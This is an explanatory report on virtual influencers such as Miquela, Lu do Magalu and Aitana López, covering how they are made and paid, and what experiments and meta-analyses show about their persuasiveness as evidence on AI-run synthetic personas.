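# Virtual influencers as early evidence on synthetic personas persuading people at scale

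## What is a virtual influencer, and who runs it?

A virtual influencer is an invented character that posts on social media in the first person and gathers followers, as a human influencer does. Its pictures are made with computer graphics or generative AI. The account's operator is the person, agency, brand or campaign that controls the character and gains from it. The best-known example is Miquela, or Lil Miquela, a computer-drawn young woman whose Instagram account dates from 2016. The character has promoted Prada, Dior and the car maker MINI, and a talent agency that normally represents actors has signed it, as Communications of the ACM reported.

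A virtual influencer is one kind of synthetic persona, an online character that its operator presents as an individual although no such person exists. A made-up voter who comments under news stories is also a synthetic persona, but not a virtual influencer, because its operator isn't trying to win it a following. In this report, an AI-run persona is one for which AI produces most of the words, images or replies and people edit little of that output. Many virtual influencers, including most of the famous ones, are not AI-run.

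In 2025 the *Journal of Business Research* published a special issue of 16 papers on virtual influencers, and its editors tried to define the term. In *Virtual influencers*, Audrezet, Koles and colleagues counted the terms their contributors used, had ChatGPT merge the contributors' definitions into a draft, revised it and sent it back for approval. The agreed definition describes "digital personas created through computer-generated imagery and/or AI", which may look like people, creatures or objects. Agencies, brands, individual creators or AI systems typically manage them and curate a storyline in which the character encounters the world "from a first-person perspective". The purpose is to engage audiences, often on behalf of brands. The definition comes from marketing scholars and leaves out political persuasion.

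It also leaves open how the operator makes the persona, who writes its words, and whether the audience learns that it is artificial (identity disclosure). Press coverage tends to use the label "AI influencer" without separating these questions. An article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) applies the label to Lu do Magalu, a character that a team of 3D artists draws for a Brazilian shop. *Cuáles son las 10 de creadoras de contenido hechas con IA* (Duran San Juan, 2026) ranks Lu first and Miquela second among creators "made with AI". A persona with AI-generated pictures may still have a human scriptwriter, and a language model may answer the messages sent to a hand-modelled one.

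### The characters and their makers

The Miquela account published its first post on 23 April 2016, according to *Explaining AI influencer* (Rijo, 2026). Trevor McFedries and Sara DeCou, the founders of Brud, a Los Angeles start-up, had the character rendered in computer graphics and did not explain what it was. For two years, people had to guess whether Miquela was real. When a YouTube host asked in 2017 whether Miquela was a real girl, the person on the phone avoided the question.

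In April 2018, a rival character called Bermuda appeared to hack Miquela's account, which had more than a million followers, and wiped it. The episode ended with a note in which Miquela confessed to not being human. BuzzFeed News' *Is Virtual Instagram Star Lil Miquela Magic, Or Just Marketing?* pointed out that the confession was also fiction. The note described Miquela as a robot from a sinister company called Cain Intelligence. No such company existed, and neither Miquela nor Bermuda was a robot; Brud had created both characters. A follower who believed the note would have known that Miquela was artificial but not whose interests the account served.

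Miquela's profile later described the character as a 19-year-old robot living in Los Angeles. Audrezet and colleagues note that people at Brud curated its posts and interactions. Miquela is computer-drawn and human-written, and has been openly artificial since 2018. The blockchain company Dapper Labs bought Brud in October 2021, according to Rijo. Some of the posts are political. *The influencers with millions of followers who don't actually exist* (Durante, 2026) mentions support for Black Lives Matter.

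Shudu, which the British photographer Cameron-James Wilson unveiled in April 2017 as a "digital supermodel", is a borderline case of a virtual influencer because the character barely spoke. The Drum's *Even better than the real thing?* (2020) calls Shudu the first of three mute models for the fashion house Balmain. According to VRROOM's *The Unstoppable Rise Of Virtual Celebs*, one woman who exchanged messages with the account knew she was writing to Wilson. Verdict reported that the news that a white man ran the persona of a dark-skinned woman drew controversy.

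Identity disclosure is hardly an issue for cartoon and animal characters, because their appearance shows that they aren't real people. These characters can evidently attract large followings without human-likeness (how closely a persona looks and behaves like a real person), whatever effect it may have on trust. Audrezet and colleagues cite Noonoouri, a doll-like fashion character with 495,000 Instagram followers, and Guggimon, a rabbit with 1.3 million. Four writers script Guggimon and a companion cat, Janky, according to Kapwing's *Virtual Influencers*, a ranking by a maker of video-editing software. The same ranking found that an animated sausage had the largest TikTok following of any virtual influencer in May 2025, at 22.1 million.

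Lu do Magalu has the longest history of these influencers. According to Axios (2026), the retailer Magazine Luiza introduced Lu in 2003 as a shopping assistant for its website, an online counterpart to the sales staff in its stores. Lu began appearing in YouTube videos in 2009, reviewing and unboxing products. Customers can identify the operator from the name, which means "Lu from Magalu". Duran San Juan put Lu's following at 9 million in October 2026, compared with 2.2 million for Miquela.

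People no longer write everything Lu says. In 2025, Kapwing described a team of 3D artists, programmers and marketers behind Lu's social media posts. On WhatsApp, customers now talk to a version of Lu that runs on more than 20 coordinated AI agents, according to Bain's *Winning with AI*. A shopper may therefore meet a scripted Lu on Instagram and then an AI-run Lu on WhatsApp, with the same name and face.

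Aitana López, a pink-haired "25-year-old from Barcelona", was created in 2023, during the generative AI period. Rubén Cruz, founder of the agency The Clueless, had been losing projects, often, he said, because the influencer or model was at fault. *Meet the Spanish AI model earning up to €10,000 a month* (Llach, 2024) describes how his team responded by creating its own model. People decide what happens in her images, which are AI-generated and then retouched.

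Disclosure of Aitana's nature has been inconsistent. In November 2023 the profile said "digital creator", and *A Spanish agency became so sick of models and influencers* (Hogg, 2023) noted that many living people use the same phrase. By June 2026 it said "virtual soul", according to *These 5 'influencers' are taking over social media* (Kandangwa, 2026). Cruz says a well-known Latin American actor wrote to ask Aitana out, not knowing that Aitana wasn't a real person. The story comes from the agency, which profits from it, and the actor is unnamed. In September 2026, Qué!'s *Influencers de IA Instagram* (2026) called Aitana the clearest example of an account to which Instagram's revised AI label applies. Mia Zelu, a persona run by an anonymous team, shows how little an operator can get away with disclosing. UTS found that the profile text mentioned the AI origin but the posts had no labels.

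### From character sheet to post

An operator building a 3D character first decides what it will look like, what sort of life it will lead and which brands might want it. Artists then model the body and face in the kind of software that film and game studios use. One such tool, MetaHuman, comes with a game engine and produces photorealistic people. Motion capture, which records a performer's movements, can supply the gestures. According to *The virtualisation of the influencer economy* (Leggett, Lammi and Mykkänen, 2026), the process takes eight to twelve weeks from first sketch to finished character.

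Each post then needs a setting. For a real location, a crew shoots live scenes and artists add the character afterwards. Often a human model stands in, and the studio lays the character's face over the model's. The Drum describes Imma, a Japanese virtual influencer, as being made this way. Leggett and colleagues estimate that a wholly digital setting takes two to three weeks for still images and about four for video. Copywriters supply the captions, and somebody has to answer the comments. The account needs designers, animators, photographers and writers for as long as it is active.

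From 2023, generative AI removed much of that labour. Rijo describes the usual process. The operator first writes a brief with a name, an age, a city, a niche such as fitness, and a backstory. The operator then adapts an image model using reference pictures, so that the character has the same face across hundreds of posts. A separate voice synthesiser produces the speech, and a language model may draft the captions and the replies to private messages.

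That last step is optional. Aitana's team decides for itself, at a weekly meeting, where the character will go and what followers will see. AI specialists and designers can then depict a weekend in Madrid without anyone travelling there. The team chose Aitana's hobbies and looks after studying which tastes were in fashion. They told Llach that within the first month they had learned that "people follow lives, not images". One update on the account showed a real breakfast bowl.

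The newer route has opened the field to amateurs. Audrezet and colleagues name two cheap tools, Creatify and Rendernet, that let individuals compete with agencies. In August 2026, *La influencer falsa de inteligencia artificial que sumó 1.300 seguidores en TikTok* (Qué!, 2026) reported that Olivia Moore, a partner at the investment firm a16z, had made a fake influencer called Janie with ChatGPT and 100 dollars. Janie gained 1,300 TikTok followers, and nobody noticed she was fake. This was one investor's experiment with a tiny audience, but in 2016 it would have needed a studio. By October, Tones's *Instagram se ha llenado de influencers creados con IA* (2026) was describing a wave of AI-made influencers on Instagram with millions of followers and the same outlandish haircut.

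### Who pays, and what the published figures are worth

Most of the money comes from brand deals, in which a company or its agency briefs the operator and agrees a fee for a set number of posts. Operators also earn money from subscriptions and from affiliate links, which pay a commission when a follower clicks through and buys. Aitana's agency charges just over €1,000 per advert, has a contract with a sports supplement company, and posts lingerie pictures on Fanvue, a subscription site. Leggett and colleagues observe that when a brand runs its own virtual influencer, the only parties involved are the brand, the platform and the consumer, and any payments from the platform go to the brand.

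The main benefit to the brand is control. The character says only what is scripted, does not age and cannot walk out of a shoot. Savings are less certain. Leggett and colleagues repeat the common view that virtual influencers are cheaper, but also cite earlier research in which they often cost more than human influencers with the same number of followers.

Published earnings figures for virtual influencers deserve very little trust. Cruz said that Aitana brought in about €3,000 in an average month and had once brought in €10,000. Hogg reported both numbers accurately, but under a headline about "up to $11,000 a month". By 2026 Kandangwa was writing that Aitana had been making over $11,600 a month in 2023, as if her best month had been typical. All of these numbers come from the agency, and Rijo points out that no auditor has checked them. Follower counts are also inconsistent. UTS credited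 Aitana with 4.3 million in August 2025, while Kandangwa found 391,000 on Instagram ten months later.

For Lu the usual figure is $2.5 million a year, and it isn't a report of income at all. Kapwing took the average price per follower that human celebrities charge for a sponsored post, multiplied it by Lu's 7.8 million followers to get $34,320 per post, and multiplied that by the 74 sponsored posts it counted in a year:

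$34,320 × 74 = $2,539,680

Kapwing did not see any contracts, and its calculation assumes, without testing it, that advertisers pay the same for a virtual influencer's followers as for a human star's. The retailer OnBuy treated every post as paid and reached nearly £13 million for 2022, according to Globetrender's *Will virtual influencers overtake human content creators?*. A casino company used much the same method the following year and got $16.2 million, a figure repeated in Nwankwo (2023). Published comparisons with human earnings also conflict. VnExpress' *Meet Lu of Magalu, world's highest-paid virtual influencer* reports that Lu makes 40 times more than human counterparts, while Esade, a business school, quotes a vendor's finding that humans earn 46 times more than AI influencers.

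Market-size forecasts are even less reliable. Grand View Research expects virtual influencers to be a $45.88 billion market by 2030, while Roots Analysis expects $298 billion by 2035. Grand View's figure for 2024, which Axios repeats, is $6 billion, a quarter of the $24 billion that Leggett and colleagues cite for all influencer marketing that year. Kapwing's estimates make this hard to believe. If Lu earned $2.54 million from sponsored Instagram posts and the runner-up, Miquela, earned $73,920, the ten highest earners together earned at most about $3.2 million. The most likely explanation is that the forecasters count much more than endorsement fees. The companies in Grand View's study include Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, and Cognex, which makes machine-vision equipment for factories.

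### Likes, intentions and effect sizes

Better evidence comes from researchers who measure how audiences respond. One of their standard measures is engagement, which means likes, comments, shares, clicks and similar responses to a post. Engagement is easy to collect but also easy to fake. Leggett and colleagues report that a hundred bogus followers can cost as little as $3, and that some influencers join "pods", private groups whose members must respond to one another's posts. Even genuine engagement is ambiguous, because a mocking comment counts the same as a compliment. BuzzFeed News judged that before the 2018 confession, most of Miquela's followers seemed intent on exposing the character as a fake. Every comment they left still added to its engagement.

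Purchase intention is how likely people say they are to buy something. A researcher shows them a post and asks how far they agree with a sentence such as "I would buy this product", usually on a scale from 1 to 7. They don't have to buy anything. Sales data are rarer and tend to come from companies with a stake in the result. WhatsApp Business says that over six weeks in late 2025 the AI version of Lu converted shoppers into buyers at three times the rate of Magalu's app and website. WhatsApp is selling the service, and customers who open a chat with a shop may already be closer to buying than those who browse.

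To compare studies that use different scales, researchers convert their results to an effect size, the size of a difference or association on a standard scale. Suppose 200 people see a skincare post from a human influencer, another 200 see the same post from a virtual one, and all of them rate their purchase intention from 1 to 7. The averages are 4.5 and 4.1. Within each group the answers have a standard deviation, a measure of their spread around the average, of 1.6. The effect size, which statisticians write as *d*, is the gap divided by the spread:

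*d* = (4.5 − 4.1) / 1.6 = 0.25

By a common convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.25 means that a random person from the human-influencer group would give a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ. Studies that relate two ratings from the same people, such as trust in a persona and purchase intention, usually report a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. The *d* of 0.25 in the example corresponds to an *r* of about 0.12. Purchase intention is a survey answer, so even a large *d* or *r* for it does not measure an effect on actual purchases.

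### Scripted personas and AI persuasion

To persuade people through an invented character, an AI system would need them to follow the character, grow used to it, and act on its advice. Virtual influencers have put people in this position for a decade, publicly and with audiences of millions. By 2024, research on virtual influencers had passed 100 publications a year, according to Audrezet and colleagues. Few other sources of evidence on synthetic personas involve real accounts, real audiences and years of exposure.

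The main limit of this evidence is that people write what most virtual influencers say. Pierre Benckendorff, who studies virtual influencers at the University of Queensland, told Communications of the ACM that people entirely controlled most of them and scripted what they did. When an experiment compares a virtual influencer with a human one, a person has generally written both messages, and the experiment varies who seems to be speaking. Such a study can show how an artificial face and life story affect trust, but not what happens when a language model composes the message, adjusts it to each follower and replies to thousands of them at once.

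In October 2024, a firm called Virtuals Protocol gave its persona Luna full control of an X account, along with a cryptocurrency wallet. Luna tipped followers for reposting, and that December it paid another AI agent a dollar's worth of tokens for a picture. In 2025, Audrezet and colleagues listed autonomous personas as a topic for future research.

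## Why do people respond to a persona they know is not a person?

Miquela has been openly artificial since 2018, yet people still write to the character as if to a friend, a crush or an enemy. Researchers suggest that people may carry over habits from dealing with other people, grow attached to a character they see every day, judge it a credible source, or think a machine more honest than a human. To explain why the response sometimes fails, they suggest that a figure that looks almost human can make people uneasy, and that people doubt a character without a body when it claims to have tasted a meal. All of these explanations may be true at once, and the studies differ in how well they separate them.

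### What followers write

*Is it real or not?* (Thompson, Igarashi and colleagues, 2025) studied how people behave outside the laboratory, using 57,086 comments on 573 Instagram posts from ten virtual influencers chosen because they looked especially human. Hearts and compliments were the most common responses, including 1,240 heart-eyed faces, 1,214 hearts, 748 uses of "beautiful" and 523 variations on "I love you". One commenter offered to take a character to dinner in Manhattan. Almost everyone addressed the character as "you", and very few praised the artists who had drawn it.

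Commenters also insulted the characters in the second person, mocking their teeth, noses and chests as though hoping to hurt them. Of 238 sick-face emojis used as insults, 236 appeared under posts by the six female characters and two under posts by the four male ones.

Even if each of these hearts and heart-eyed faces came in a separate comment, they would make up only about 4% of the comments, and declarations of love less than 1%. Many people were unsure what they were looking at. One asked what CGI meant, and others told admirers that they were wasting their time on a robot. The characters in the sample were highly realistic, so some admirers may have mistaken them for real people.

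Unlike the study by Thompson and colleagues, *Real Talk, Virtual Faces* (Chaudhry, Benabderrahmane and Rahwan, 2026) included human influencers for comparison. It paired three virtual performers on YouTube, including Miquela, with human channels of similar size and subject, and used AI classifiers to sort 69,498 comments by topic and tone.

| Share of comments | Virtual performers | Human performers |
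|---|---|---|
| Positive in tone | 66.9% | 76.6% |
| Negative in tone | 12.5% | 6.7% |
| About artificial identity | 18.4% | 0.5% |
| Questioning authenticity | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| About appearance | 17.0% | 15.9% |

Commenters therefore do discuss artificiality under the virtual performers' videos, but more than four in five comments don't mention it, and two thirds are positive. Comments on sensitive subjects are more negative. Among comments about mental health, 80.6% were negative under the virtual performers' videos, compared with 42.1% under the human ones. Chaudhry and colleagues are right not to attribute the differences to virtuality, because with only three pairs, one unpopular creator could account for much of the gap.

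### Social habits and one-sided attachment

The simplest explanation is habit. According to the Computers Are Social Actors theory, people respond to a machine with human features much as they would to a person. Saumer, Neureiter and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial presence, real-life influence?*, cite earlier experiments in which people were polite to machines, felt for a robot in distress and applied gender stereotypes to machines. The lopsided insults on Instagram fit that pattern. T. Makana Chock, who directs the Extended Reality Lab at Syracuse University, similarly argues in Boccacino (2025), *How Much Do We Trust Virtual Influencers?*, that people apply the rules of social life even to an avatar they know to be virtual, and more so when it makes eye contact and shows emotion.

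Comments can't settle whether people respond socially to an influencer they know is artificial. A study by Zheran Liu, Juan Mundel and Patricia Huddleston comes closer, because its participants knew that the influencer endorsing a product was AI-generated. Michigan State University's *Why consumers connect with AI influencers* (2026) reports that participants considered whether they liked it, trusted it and felt understood by it, as they might with a person, but also how useful it was, as they might with an app. Those who felt a stronger connection were more willing to accept AI influencers and more inclined to buy what this one promoted.

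Those links between attachment and buying are correlations, based on people's immediate reactions to an endorsement. A person who already wants the product may warm to whoever is selling it, and some people rate everything highly. To show that attachment causes buying, researchers would have to strengthen attachment in one randomly chosen group and compare what the groups bought.

Media researchers have long studied the sense of connection that Liu and colleagues measured. In 1956 Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described how audiences come to feel that they know a performer who has never heard of them. Researchers call the reaction during a single viewing a parasocial interaction. A parasocial relationship is a lasting, one-sided sense of knowing a media figure personally. Social media makes the relationship less clearly one-sided, since a follower can hope for a reply. Mrad, Ramadan and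 colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Influencers Versus Real Connections*, found that followers of virtual influencers interact with one another, while their exchange with the character only seems to be two-way.

The most carefully matched comparison for a single viewing is in *Parasocial interactions with real and virtual influencers* (Stein, Breves and Anders, 2022). The researchers searched hundreds of channels on the streaming site Twitch and found two streamers, the virtual CodeMiko and the human MeghanYeah, who had played the same stretch of the same horror game in similar witch costumes. They cut each recording to three minutes and showed each of 179 people, most of them students, one of the two. On a five-point scale of parasocial interaction, CodeMiko averaged 3.09 and MeghanYeah 3.00. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 0.25-point lead for the virtual streamer to a 0.07-point lead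 for the human one, so any human advantage in this pair of videos was tiny.

Stein and colleagues found that the near-tie came from influences that cancelled out. Viewers thought CodeMiko had less of a human mind and was less like themselves, and those who thought so responded less strongly. The team estimated that the human streamer gained 0.10 points from seeming to have a more human mind and 0.09 from seeming more similar to the viewer, but lost 0.26 for reasons the experiment did not measure. Stein and colleagues suspect that CodeMiko's novelty explains the loss. If they are right, CodeMiko's advantage should fade as virtual characters become ordinary. Viewers were also responding to a human performance with a digital face, because a performer, Youna Kang, controls CodeMiko live.

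Three minutes is also little time to form an attachment. MediaCat's *Study* reports a longer Dutch experiment, in which 185 young women followed either a human influencer or a supposedly AI-generated one for a month. Both groups saw the same profile, except that the researchers put the supposedly AI-generated influencer's photos through a cartoon filter and added hashtags such as #virtualinfluencer. Participants saw a post or story every day and answered questions five times. Attachment developed through the same stages in both groups. When the researchers announced on the last day that there would be no more posts, the two groups reported similar feelings about the loss. This is the best evidence that a clear label does not prevent attachment, though all the participants were women and the virtual influencer was a real person behind a filter.

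Saumer and colleagues did find an advantage for the human-looking version of an influencer. They showed 443 people in Britain, aged 16 to 26, three Instagram posts in which a young woman called Ava described her insomnia and gave advice on it. One group saw ordinary photographs, another saw photographs retouched to look computer-made, and a third saw a cartoon version. The researchers didn't tell participants which version they were seeing. On a seven-point scale, parasocial interaction was 0.31 points lower for the retouched Ava than for the Ava in ordinary photographs, and 0.59 points lower for the cartoon, or about a fifth and two fifths of a standard deviation.

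But the weaker attachment made little difference to what people planned to do. Saumer and colleagues found that the type of influencer had no direct effect on people's intentions to improve their sleep, for example by avoiding caffeine. Each extra point of parasocial interaction was associated with intentions 0.28 points higher. Even if that link were causal, the cartoon's 0.59-point deficit in parasocial interaction would lower intentions by only about 0.17 points out of seven. An invented woman was roughly as persuasive about insomnia as a real one, at least to people who had been told nothing about her.

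### Credibility and missing senses

Besides attachment, people may also follow advice because the adviser seems to know what they are talking about. Source credibility is how expert, trustworthy and attractive an audience judges a speaker to be. In *Making Sense?*, Zhou, Yan and Jiang (2023) compared ratings of virtual and human versions of an influencer in three pretests of 180 to 200 people each, and found no significant difference in any of these qualities. Groups of about 100 would often miss a difference smaller than a *d* of 0.4, so virtual influencers could still be rated modestly lower. *Is the Virtual Less Authentic?*, a review of international research, describes a large group of publications in which the more credible influencer is sometimes the human and sometimes the virtual one, depending on the product, the setting and the audience.

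The experiences a persona claims to have had matter more clearly. When the virtual influencer Ling posted a picture of herself applying Gucci lipstick and praised how it felt, Chinese consumers objected that she couldn't feel anything. Zhou and colleagues call this perceived sensory deficiency. In their first experiment, 200 people read a profile of a character named Rico, described either as virtual or as human, and rated his five senses. On a seven-point scale, the virtual Rico scored about 0.8 points lower than the human one on touch, smell and taste, but no lower on sight and hearing, even though a virtual character can't see or hear either. The researchers suggest that people are used to cameras and voice assistants, and find it easier to imagine a machine seeing than tasting.

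They then had virtual and human influencers recommend various products. The recommendations differed only in which sense they appealed to. For the hotel, restaurant and T-shirt, the figures below are average intentions to book, eat or buy on a scale from 1 to 7. For the headphones, the figures are the percentage of people who clicked on a real advertisement.

| Product and claim | Virtual influencer | Human influencer |
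|---|---|---|
| Hotel: looks | 3.44 | 3.51 |
| Hotel: smell | 2.86 | 3.64 |
| Restaurant: looks | 3.92 | 3.77 |
| Restaurant: taste | 3.05 | 4.34 |
| T-shirt: looks | 2.44 | 2.25 |
| T-shirt: feel | 1.97 | 2.56 |
| T-shirt: no sense mentioned | 2.31 | 2.09 |
| Headphones: sound | 1.58% | 1.10% |
| Headphones: feel | 0.70% | 2.00% |

The virtual influencer did significantly worse than the human one whenever the claim was about smell, taste or touch, and no worse otherwise. In the restaurant test, the gap in the taste condition was large, with a *d* of about 0.84. The headphone test is the most valuable because its 6,522 viewers were shoppers on a real website who didn't know they were in an experiment. But it rests on few clicks, with 11 for the virtual influencer's claim about feel and 37 for the human's.

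The restaurant experiment also tested why this happens. People found it hard to imagine the virtual Rico tasting the food. Those who found it harder rated Rico's sense of taste lower, and those who rated it lower were less keen to eat there. Zhou and colleagues examined and rejected other explanations, including that the character was unsettling and that the effect came from persuasion knowledge, which is a person's awareness that someone is trying to persuade them and their ways of coping with it. In a final experiment, telling people about technology that would let a virtual influencer feel and taste reduced the penalty.

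This scepticism gives the public only narrow protection. An operator can avoid it by changing one word, from "tastes great" to "looks great". It may offer no protection when the persona gives an opinion on a candidate or a tax, since such opinions don't depend on being able to taste anything, but Zhou and colleagues tested only products and services.

### The belief that machines are impartial

Some people may trust a virtual influencer *because* it is artificial, assuming that machines are more objective and less biased than humans. Researchers call this mental shortcut the machine heuristic. Chock told Boccacino that in the Syracuse lab's research, people who strongly held this belief rated virtual influencers as more influential than human ones.

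The published experiment that Chock co-authored supports a more limited claim. In *Virtual Influencers vs. Human Influencers in the Context of Influencer Marketing* (2024), 130 students at a Western European university looked at Instagram profiles and smartphone advertisements featuring Lucy and Rozy, two existing virtual influencers. Everyone saw the same pictures, but one group read that Lucy and Rozy were virtual and the other read descriptions that presented them as human. The students then rated how genuine, real and authentic the two seemed on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 4.19 with the virtual label and 3.59 with the human label (*d* of about 0.43), although the researchers had expected the human label to score higher. The virtual label did even better among students with more faith in machines.

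The experiment measured perceived authenticity, not influence. Students who found the pair more authentic also trusted them more, and those who trusted them more were more willing to buy the phone, but these are also correlations. The researchers suggest that the surprising result may have arisen because virtual influencers were new to many of the students and because a smartphone suits a digital character.

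The comparison is also flawed because students in the "human" group were looking at computer-made faces with a false label. The researchers removed ten who already knew that Lucy and Rozy were virtual, but others may have sensed that something was wrong with the pictures, and one of the three questions was whether the influencers seemed real. An honest label might therefore have scored higher than a false one whatever the students believed about machines. That would not explain why faith in machines made a difference, so this result is still the better evidence for the heuristic. But the researchers measured that faith without varying it, so a related trait, such as a general liking for technology, could be responsible.

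If the heuristic does operate, it misleads people about most virtual influencers, whose words come from people with something to sell.

### Does looking more human help?

In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like artificial figures more as they become more humanlike, until the figures seem almost human and liking gives way to unease. This dip is called the uncanny valley. *Designing Influence with Virtual Characters* (2025) points out that an operator who believes the social-actors theory should make a character as lifelike as possible, while one who worries about the uncanny valley might prefer a cartoon.

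The evidence is divided on whether people respond better to humanlike or cartoonish virtual influencers. Saumer and colleagues' participants felt closer to the lifelike Ava than to the cartoon, and Chock says that people are more likely to trust a figure that resembles a human than one with cartoonish features, provided it avoids the uncanny valley. But in three experiments, Qu (2025), in *AI Avatars and Virtual Influencers*, found that people trusted human-like virtual influencers less than either anime-style ones or humans. In an experiment described in NIM Marketing Intelligence Review's *Influencer Marketing and the Creator Economy*, a cartoonish virtual influencer consistently did better than a humanlike one and seemed less eerie. MediaCat's *Influencer study* also reports that cartoonish virtual influencers did better than realistic ones, although attitudes to the brand were similar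 whoever promoted it.

Part of the answer is that realism has both good and bad effects. *Sponsored by a robot?* tested the two theories together in an online experiment with 293 people. The more human a virtual influencer seemed to participants, the eerier they found it, but also the more attractive and authentic. A study that measures only trust or only purchase intention captures the net effect, and a small change in the influencer's picture could make that effect positive or negative.

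The results must also depend on how realistic the "realistic" character is. Pan, Qin and Zhang (2024) compared cartoon, medium-realistic and hyper-realistic virtual influencers in livestream selling and found that purchase intention was lowest for the medium-realistic ones. Saumer's lifelike Ava was a retouched photograph of a real woman, which puts it near the top of any scale of realism. The cartoon Ava was a converted photograph, not a character that an artist had designed to be charming. Realism may therefore have won because the realistic version was very good and the cartoon wasn't. This explanation is plausible but hard to check across studies, because each team chooses its own pictures and there is no common measure of realism.

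Setting also matters. Qu found that people trusted virtual influencers more when they were pictured in a virtual environment or beside another virtual character than in a real street or next to a human. In a real café, people can compare a lifelike character with the humans around it. Huddleston, of the Michigan State team, cautions that a very humanlike influencer may also look like an attempt to trick consumers. Unlike uncanniness, this suspicion would get worse with a flawless likeness, and it should arise only in people who know or guess that the influencer isn't human. The participants who preferred the lifelike Ava hadn't been told this, which is consistent with Huddleston's idea but doesn't test it.

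The explanation that fits the most results is that people respond more to an apparent mind than to a lifelike face. In the Twitch experiment, once the team accounted for the other ratings, viewers' response was linked to how human the streamer's mind seemed but not measurably to how human the streamer looked. Thompson and colleagues surveyed 209 followers of virtual influencers and found that they felt closer to a character they considered honest and capable of thought, but that a human appearance made no difference. In the NIM Marketing Intelligence Review experiment, people also found the cartoon that beat its humanlike rival more expressive and thought it had more personality. All three results depend on ratings that participants gave after seeing the character, so they may have liked it first and formed the impression of a mind afterwards.

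Showing emotion is not enough to create that impression. In Thompson and colleagues' survey, followers who believed that a character could feel guilt or shame were not significantly closer to it. Using Instagram data and three further experiments, Qu found that people considered virtual influencers who expressed negative emotions more uncanny than those who expressed positive ones, trusted them less, and were less willing to buy what they promoted. People may doubt the sadness of a character that has no life, just as they may doubt its opinion of food.

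If an apparent mind is what matters, an operator would gain more from improving a persona's conversation than its graphics. However, the people who watched CodeMiko or read Ava's posts received no replies from either persona.

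## Do virtual influencers sell as well as human ones?

In experiments, people tend to think better of human influencers than of virtual ones. They may be about as willing to buy what a virtual influencer promotes, although the main reviews disagree. Few researchers have checked what people actually buy.

### Attitudes and intentions

The experiments with CodeMiko, Ava and Rico each tested one or two characters, so their results may depend on which characters the researchers chose. A meta-analysis reduces this problem by averaging the effect sizes from many studies, usually giving more weight to more precise ones. Researchers then check whether some kinds of study produce larger effects than others.

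*A Meta-Analytic Comparison of Human Influencers and Virtual Influencers Across Different Levels* (Chu, Looi and Liu, 2026) combined 46 experiments. People had worse attitudes towards virtual influencers and their messages than towards human influencers and theirs. But the two did equally well on perceptions of the message, behavioural intentions and actual behaviour.

*Integrating Frameworks in Human-Computer Interaction*, an earlier conference paper by the same team (Looi, Chu and Liu, 2025), drew on 75 experiments with 27,711 participants and also found that virtual influencers were generally less persuasive, mainly in shaping perceptions and attitudes. The two analyses probably share many experiments, so they aren't independent confirmations. A third analysis, *Do Virtual Influencers Really Persuade?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, including Looi, 2025), pooled 48 studies and found significant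 differences in how consumers respond to virtual and human influencers.

Moji Barari, Eisend and Pratap Jain (2025) reached a conclusion less favourable to virtual influencers in *A Meta-analysis of the Effectiveness of Social Media Influencers*. They pooled 571 effect sizes from 135 experiments and found that human influencers were more effective than virtual ones, celebrities and brands' own posts. Many of the experiments compared human influencers with something other than virtual ones, so the evidence on virtual influencers is thinner than these totals suggest.

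The two teams therefore disagree mainly about whether the human advantage extends to intentions, rather than to actual buying. According to the web appendix to *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Social Media Influencers*, the researchers pooled only purchase intention because earlier studies had mostly measured that and not actual behaviour. Chu and colleagues' "behavioural intentions" are a broader category. The teams may also have used different studies. Moji Barari and colleagues searched only up to July 2024, according to *How and When Do Virtual Influencers Work?* (Nguyen and Wu, 2026). Many experiments have appeared since.

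The most likely explanation is that the average gap in purchase intention is small. Suppose people rate a virtual influencer's credibility 0.3 standard deviations lower than a human's. In a meta-analysis of virtual influencers, Nguyen and Wu estimated that one extra standard deviation of credibility goes with 0.46 standard deviations of purchase intention. If that link is causal, the gap in purchase intention would be

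0.3 × 0.46 ≈ 0.14

A researcher would need about 800 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. The experiments that Looi and colleagues pooled averaged about 370 participants each, so most would fail to detect it. Whether the pooled result is significant could then depend on which experiments a team includes.

In four studies summarised by Audrezet and colleagues, Kobuszewski Volles and colleagues found that people considered virtual influencers unique, and that this helped to offset doubts about their trustworthiness, particularly among people who identified strongly with the character.

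There is therefore good evidence that human influencers do better than virtual ones on attitudes. Any average advantage in purchase intention is probably small, though finding no significant difference doesn't rule one out.

### Which virtual influencers do better?

Nguyen and Wu's own meta-analysis covers 76 studies from 2018 to 2025. They left out experiments that compared virtual influencers with humans, so their results help to explain why some virtual influencers do better than others, but not whether humans do better than virtual influencers. The total sample of 64,545 is misleading because it adds up the samples for ten relationships between variables, counting anyone whose answers contributed to several of them more than once. The largest sample for a single relationship is 14,853.

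The table gives the average correlations between people's ratings of a virtual influencer and their purchase intention. "Involvement", which Nguyen and Wu call "customer engagement", covers survey answers about empathy, satisfaction and willingness to follow, not counts of likes.

| Rating | Studies | Participants | Correlation with purchase intention | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
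| Human-likeness | 32 | 10,858 | 0.55 | 0.38 to 0.68 |
| Source credibility | 41 | 14,853 | 0.55 | 0.44 to 0.64 |
| Involvement | 27 | 9,191 | 0.74 | 0.62 to 0.82 |
| Attitude | 12 | 4,213 | 0.75 | 0.58 to 0.86 |

Nguyen and Wu then fitted a model in which human-likeness affects purchase intention directly and through credibility. An increase of one standard deviation in human-likeness goes with an increase of 0.43 standard deviations in credibility. Multiplying 0.43 by credibility's total effect on purchase intention, 0.46, gives an indirect effect of about 0.20. Adding the direct effect of 0.25 gives human-likeness a total effect of 0.45.

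These correlations are large by the standards of psychology, but they probably overstate the real relationships, because some people rate everything highly and liking a character may make it seem more human. The results also vary widely between studies. For all four correlations in the table, chance explains only about 1% of that variation, so a new study's result could be far from the average.

The analysis also can't show whether a lifelike face or an apparent mind matters more, because Nguyen and Wu's measure of human-likeness combines appearance, behaviour and emotional expression. It can't test for an uncanny valley either, because a correlation fits a straight line and would miss a dip just short of full realism. Nguyen and Wu still advise brands to avoid characters that look too realistic, but that advice is based on uncanny valley theory rather than their data.

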